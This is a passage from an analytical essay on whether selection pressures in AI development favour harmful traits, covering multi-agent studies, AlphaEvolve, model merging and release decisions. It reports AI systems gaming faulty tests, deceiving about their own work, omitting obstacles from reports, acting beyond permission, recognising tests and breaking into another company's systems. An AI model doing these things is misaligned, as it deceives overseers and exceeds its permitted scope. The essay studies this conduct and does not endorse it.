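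People also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, in 56.2% of 925 choices, so the gain in popularity was not limited to the simulated audience. Because the comparison is with untrained models, some of the change in honesty might come from training a model on its own messages, regardless of which ones the audience picked.

No population of models evolved in this study. The losing messages disappeared, but each model had exactly one successor, and gradient descent made all the changes. The study is therefore strong evidence that claim 3 offers limited protection even when claim 1 is true. A model with no rivals to replace it became more misleading because its developers had let an audience choose among its messages. The study does not test claim 4, because a false sales pitch helped the seller but did not lead to more copies of the model or keep it in use longer.

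### Teams with no evolutionary history

Hendrycks expects AI teams to suffer from internal rivalry. In two sets of experiments from 2026, teams of AI agents behaved worse than single agents, although the agents had never competed to reproduce.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and others, compared single agents with teams running on the same model across twelve tasks. Ten were consultancy tasks, which involved giving business advice in situations where real companies had broken the law. The other two involved writing software, one program to recommend news articles and another to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams generally did better than single agents on the business goal but worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, Shen and colleagues measured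 ethics with a grader based on Anthropic's published principles for the model.

One task was to advise a regional bank on how to make more profit from consumer loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable borrowers and suggested a financial health programme. The team proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes and offering them loans that would refinance automatically. In a summary of the study, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, on scales from 0 to 1, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. Single agents refused more often in general, but this explains only about a fifth of the difference in ethics on the consultancy tasks. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

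The transcripts contain little sign of rivalry. Managers split the work into narrow pieces, and agents projecting revenue or searching the web did not consider whether the plan was right. When some agents objected, the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the final proposal drew on the agents who had gone along with the request. In the software teams, reviewers approved work without checking it properly. Human organisations have similar problems, but here they arose from how the team divided and passed on its work, and no agent had to gain anything from them.

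Changing the model had a larger effect than changing the team's structure. With Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested for safety as an agent, the ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and almost disappeared in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. GPT models showed no consistent gap. So developers who shape a single model can also improve a team of its copies, as claim 3 would suggest, but not reliably. The study has no bearing on claim 4, because no agent's survival was at stake.

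Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents each received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code failed. The only way to pass was a trick that the instructions forbade. When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, labelled to show whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

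Rejecting a cheat did not stop others from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. Behaviour also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

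All the agents had fixed weights and none left offspring, but a method of passing the test spread among them by something like selection. Methods differed, and agents imitated accepted ones more. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The criterion came partly from the developers' own automated check, which accepted what their instructions forbade. This is a problem for claim 3 even without selection among models, because agents can respond to a criterion their developers never meant to set. The experiments leave claim 4 open, since cheating did not lead to more copies of an agent.

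The habit of cheating did not reliably outlast the conversation in which an agent acquired it. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, with nothing in the record. Of those who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had started with an empty record. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Training the next model on a team's accepted work could pass the habit on much more strongly, because gradient descent would then encode the cheats in its weights.

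## Observation of practice: how much AI development works this way

The objection is about how companies make advanced AI, so experiments on hens and small merged models cannot settle it. By late 2026, evolutionary search was a regular part of the engineering around AI models, most visibly at Google. There is much less public evidence that leading companies breed the models themselves. But companies do choose between whole models, and that kind of selection needs no evolutionary algorithm.

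### AlphaEvolve inside Google

AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini to rewrite programs and selects which ones to keep by score, is the best-documented hybrid in industrial use. Google DeepMind reported that, by May 2025, a program AlphaEvolve produced had been running in Google's data centres for more than a year. The program is a simple rule that helps rate how well a machine suits a computing job, and it is used in Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines. Other results followed in chip design, databases and kernels, the small pieces of code that do a chip's most repetitive calculations.

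| What AlphaEvolve changed | Published result | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Borg's scheduling rule | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average | 2025 |
| Arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU | Removes unnecessary bits while giving the same answers | 2025 |
| Matrix multiplication kernel used by Gemini | 23% faster, which cuts Gemini's training time by 1% | 2025 |
| FlashAttention, a kernel common in language models | Up to 32.5% faster | 2025 |
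| Storage rules in Google's Spanner database | 20% less surplus writing of data | 2026 |

The Gemini kernel attracts the most interest because AlphaEvolve also uses Gemini in its search. AlphaEvolve looked for a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into tiles. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it used only measured running times and had no description of the hardware. The two percentages imply that this kernel had taken up only about a twentieth of Gemini's training time. The faster kernel would shorten a 100-day training run by one day.

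This loop improves the tools that train a model, but it selects among ways of tiling a matrix, not among models. Suppose Google were developing two versions of Gemini, one of which admitted its mistakes more often. The faster kernel would shorten the training of both by the same 1%, so it would give neither an advantage.

In a May 2026 update, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve as a core component of its infrastructure and a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. It also reported that AlphaEvolve had taken two days to find better rules for deciding which data to drop from fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. The update gives no newer figure for Gemini's training, so the 1% reduction in training time reported in 2025 is still the latest published measure of how much AlphaEvolve speeds up the training of the model it runs on.

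Some newer uses affect the models more directly. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models and also improved the model's quality, so the evolved code changed what the model learned. Google DeepMind also mentions applications to the building blocks of neural networks and to synthetic data, which is training examples generated by a program. An evolved data generator could influence a model's character. If the score rewarded only better coding, a generator whose examples also taught flattery could win, even though nobody chose the flattery. Google DeepMind reports no such case, and selection would still act on the generator, not the model.

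Other companies can now run the same kind of search. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud in December 2025, and the product became generally available in July 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, customers must supply a working program and the metrics for judging its replacements. A person therefore always supplies the fitness criterion.

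All of these figures come from the company that sells the product. Google DeepMind lists its successes without saying how many searches produced nothing useful, and "up to 32.5%" is the best case. The figures are good evidence that evolved programs are in production, but weaker evidence of how much a typical search achieves.

### Merging in released models

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* calls merging a mainstream part of language-model development, helped by free toolkits such as MergeKit. Merged models have reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Merging grew out of a 2018 technique that averages several checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from a single training run. The averaged model often performs better on new data than the last checkpoint.

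Several developers of downloadable models describe merging in their technical reports. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports averaging models from runs that used different data or settings. The Allen Institute for AI repeated the last stage of training its OLMo 2 models with the data in different orders, then averaged the results. For Command A, a 2025 model for businesses, Cohere trained separate specialists in areas such as code and safety and then merged them, which is closer to Sakana AI's approach. Evolved merge recipes appear mainly in research models, including Sakana AI's.

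If a developer takes a plain average of three runs, each contributes a third of the final weights. All three then leave the same number of descendants, so the selection term in Price's equation is zero. Selection occurs when the developer drops a poor run, or tries several mixtures and keeps the best. Even then, it may last only one round, whereas Sakana AI's search ran for more than a hundred.

Much less is public about the strongest closed models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish far more about how they test these models than about how they train them, so an outsider cannot tell whether a merge went into GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Merging takes little compute and is common elsewhere, so closed developers have probably used it. It is less certain that they have run an evolutionary search over merging recipes, because the search has to test many merged models and each test takes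 more compute as the models grow. These are guesses based on incentives, however, and a company could run such a search for years without disclosing it.

### Releases and successors

Developers also select among models by hand. They compare checkpoints, decide which versions to release, and build the next version from what they kept. Lewontin's conditions hold loosely because the versions differ, later ones inherit weights, data or designs from earlier ones, and a version the developer rejects may have no successors.

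GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent example of a rejected model. OpenAI planned to launch it in October 2026 but scrapped the release in late September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. It was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that could be unsafe.

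Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story, says that GPT-6.1 Astra surpassed OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. It was also less "lazy", OpenAI's term for giving up too early. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and getting it to persist when it meets obstacles. A company that selected for performance alone would have released the model. Hendrycks's argument implies that competition will push companies towards doing so. OpenAI was trying to win software developers from Anthropic, and it made its announcement one day before a conference for them.

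In this case a human criterion overrode a commercial one, which supports claim 3, that developers choose what training rewards. How strongly it supports the claim depends on how often this happens. The Wall Street Journal called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. But companies may also reject models without announcing it, or release models with similar faults that their tests missed, and outsiders can't count either kind.

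It is also unclear whether OpenAI ended a model lineage or only a product when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* (2026), the company planned to keep refining the underlying model, and that work could shape later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after the cancellation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares its performance with that of GPT-6 Astra, the previous public Astra model, but the comparison does not show which model GPT-6.2 Astra was built from. If it descends from the shelved model, OpenAI corrected that lineage through further training, but if it descends from GPT-6 Astra by another route, the shelved line may have ended.

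The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not clearly improve on the trait that had mattered. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety document, which reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz infers that such tests will become more misleading over time. Ofria's self-copying programs evolved to behave differently in a test environment, but two or three model versions are far too few to show that selection had the same effect here, and ordinary training could have produced the change.

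### Training changes more than culling does

A company can choose between only a few whole models, which limits what selection can achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains four versions of a model. On average, the versions hide their mistakes in 10% of tests, and each typically differs from that average by one percentage point. The most honest of the four would hide its mistakes in about 9% of tests, and the most honest of forty in about 7.8%. A change in training that halved the average rate would lower it to 5% and would need only one model.

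OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra suggests a large effect of this kind. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity task broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a later test based on the incident, which gave models very hard tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attempted this in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI attributes the general improvement in Astra's alignment to several changes in training, including more careful grading during reinforcement learning, which count as transmission in Price's terms. The test result may make the model look safer than it is, since Mowshowitz considers GPT-6 Astra highly aware of being tested.

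People can also intervene before a model is finished. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for future versions of Astra until late August. Such pauses delay a lineage without ending it. OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before the company's own staff can use it, which can stop a model earlier than a release decision would.

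A model can influence its successors without being released to the public. The Wall Street Journal reports that many of the publicly known security incidents at OpenAI involved internal models that the company never intended to release. Such a model could still write code for the next one, generate its training data or grade its answers. Similarly, the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua, in *OpenAI випустила GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reports that Aidan Clark, an OpenAI vice-president, spoke of using earlier models to oversee Astra's training. Models can pass on a preference even through output that seems unrelated to it, so a model's dispositions may carry over to later models even if customers never use it.

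### Rivals and the release criterion

A developer's standard for release may depend on what its competitors do. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025 and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under such a rule, the least careful company can lead the others to relax their requirements, as Hendrycks fears.

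The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In August OpenAI paused some model work, while Anthropic said its own safety measures were strong enough for it to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that this split could put the two on different release schedules as both prepared to go public. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX endorsed the idea. By November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described the two companies as competing fiercely for business customers. OpenAI withheld one model for about two months, which is too short a time to show what a company would do if caution kept losing it customers.

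### How much people still direct

Running an evolutionary search still takes considerable human work. When Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to design safety probes for Gemini, they first built an environment for the search and tried a small run. They then checked the results on measures that the search had not optimised, worked out why those measures lagged, and started a larger run, which brought new bottlenecks to fix. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to calculations on encrypted data, a programmer likewise starts by supplying expert instructions, initial code and an evaluator.

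It is harder to establish how much AI development as a whole still depends on people. In the safety document that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The rating covers the model's capabilities, so it does not show how much of OpenAI's research the model does or how closely people supervise it.

Companies' descriptions of their own work call for some caution, because companies have reasons to sound in control when writing about safety and fast when promoting products. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve's chip work as a collaboration between AI and hardware engineers. A year later its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, spoke of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". Both descriptions can be true, but they differ in emphasis, and neither measures how much of the work the engineers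 did.

Knowing exactly how much of the work humans do would not show who controls selection. Selection would still be guided if an AI wrote code without help but people had set its tests and decided which models to build next. If AIs made those decisions, people could lose control of the fitness criterion while still contributing to most code changes.
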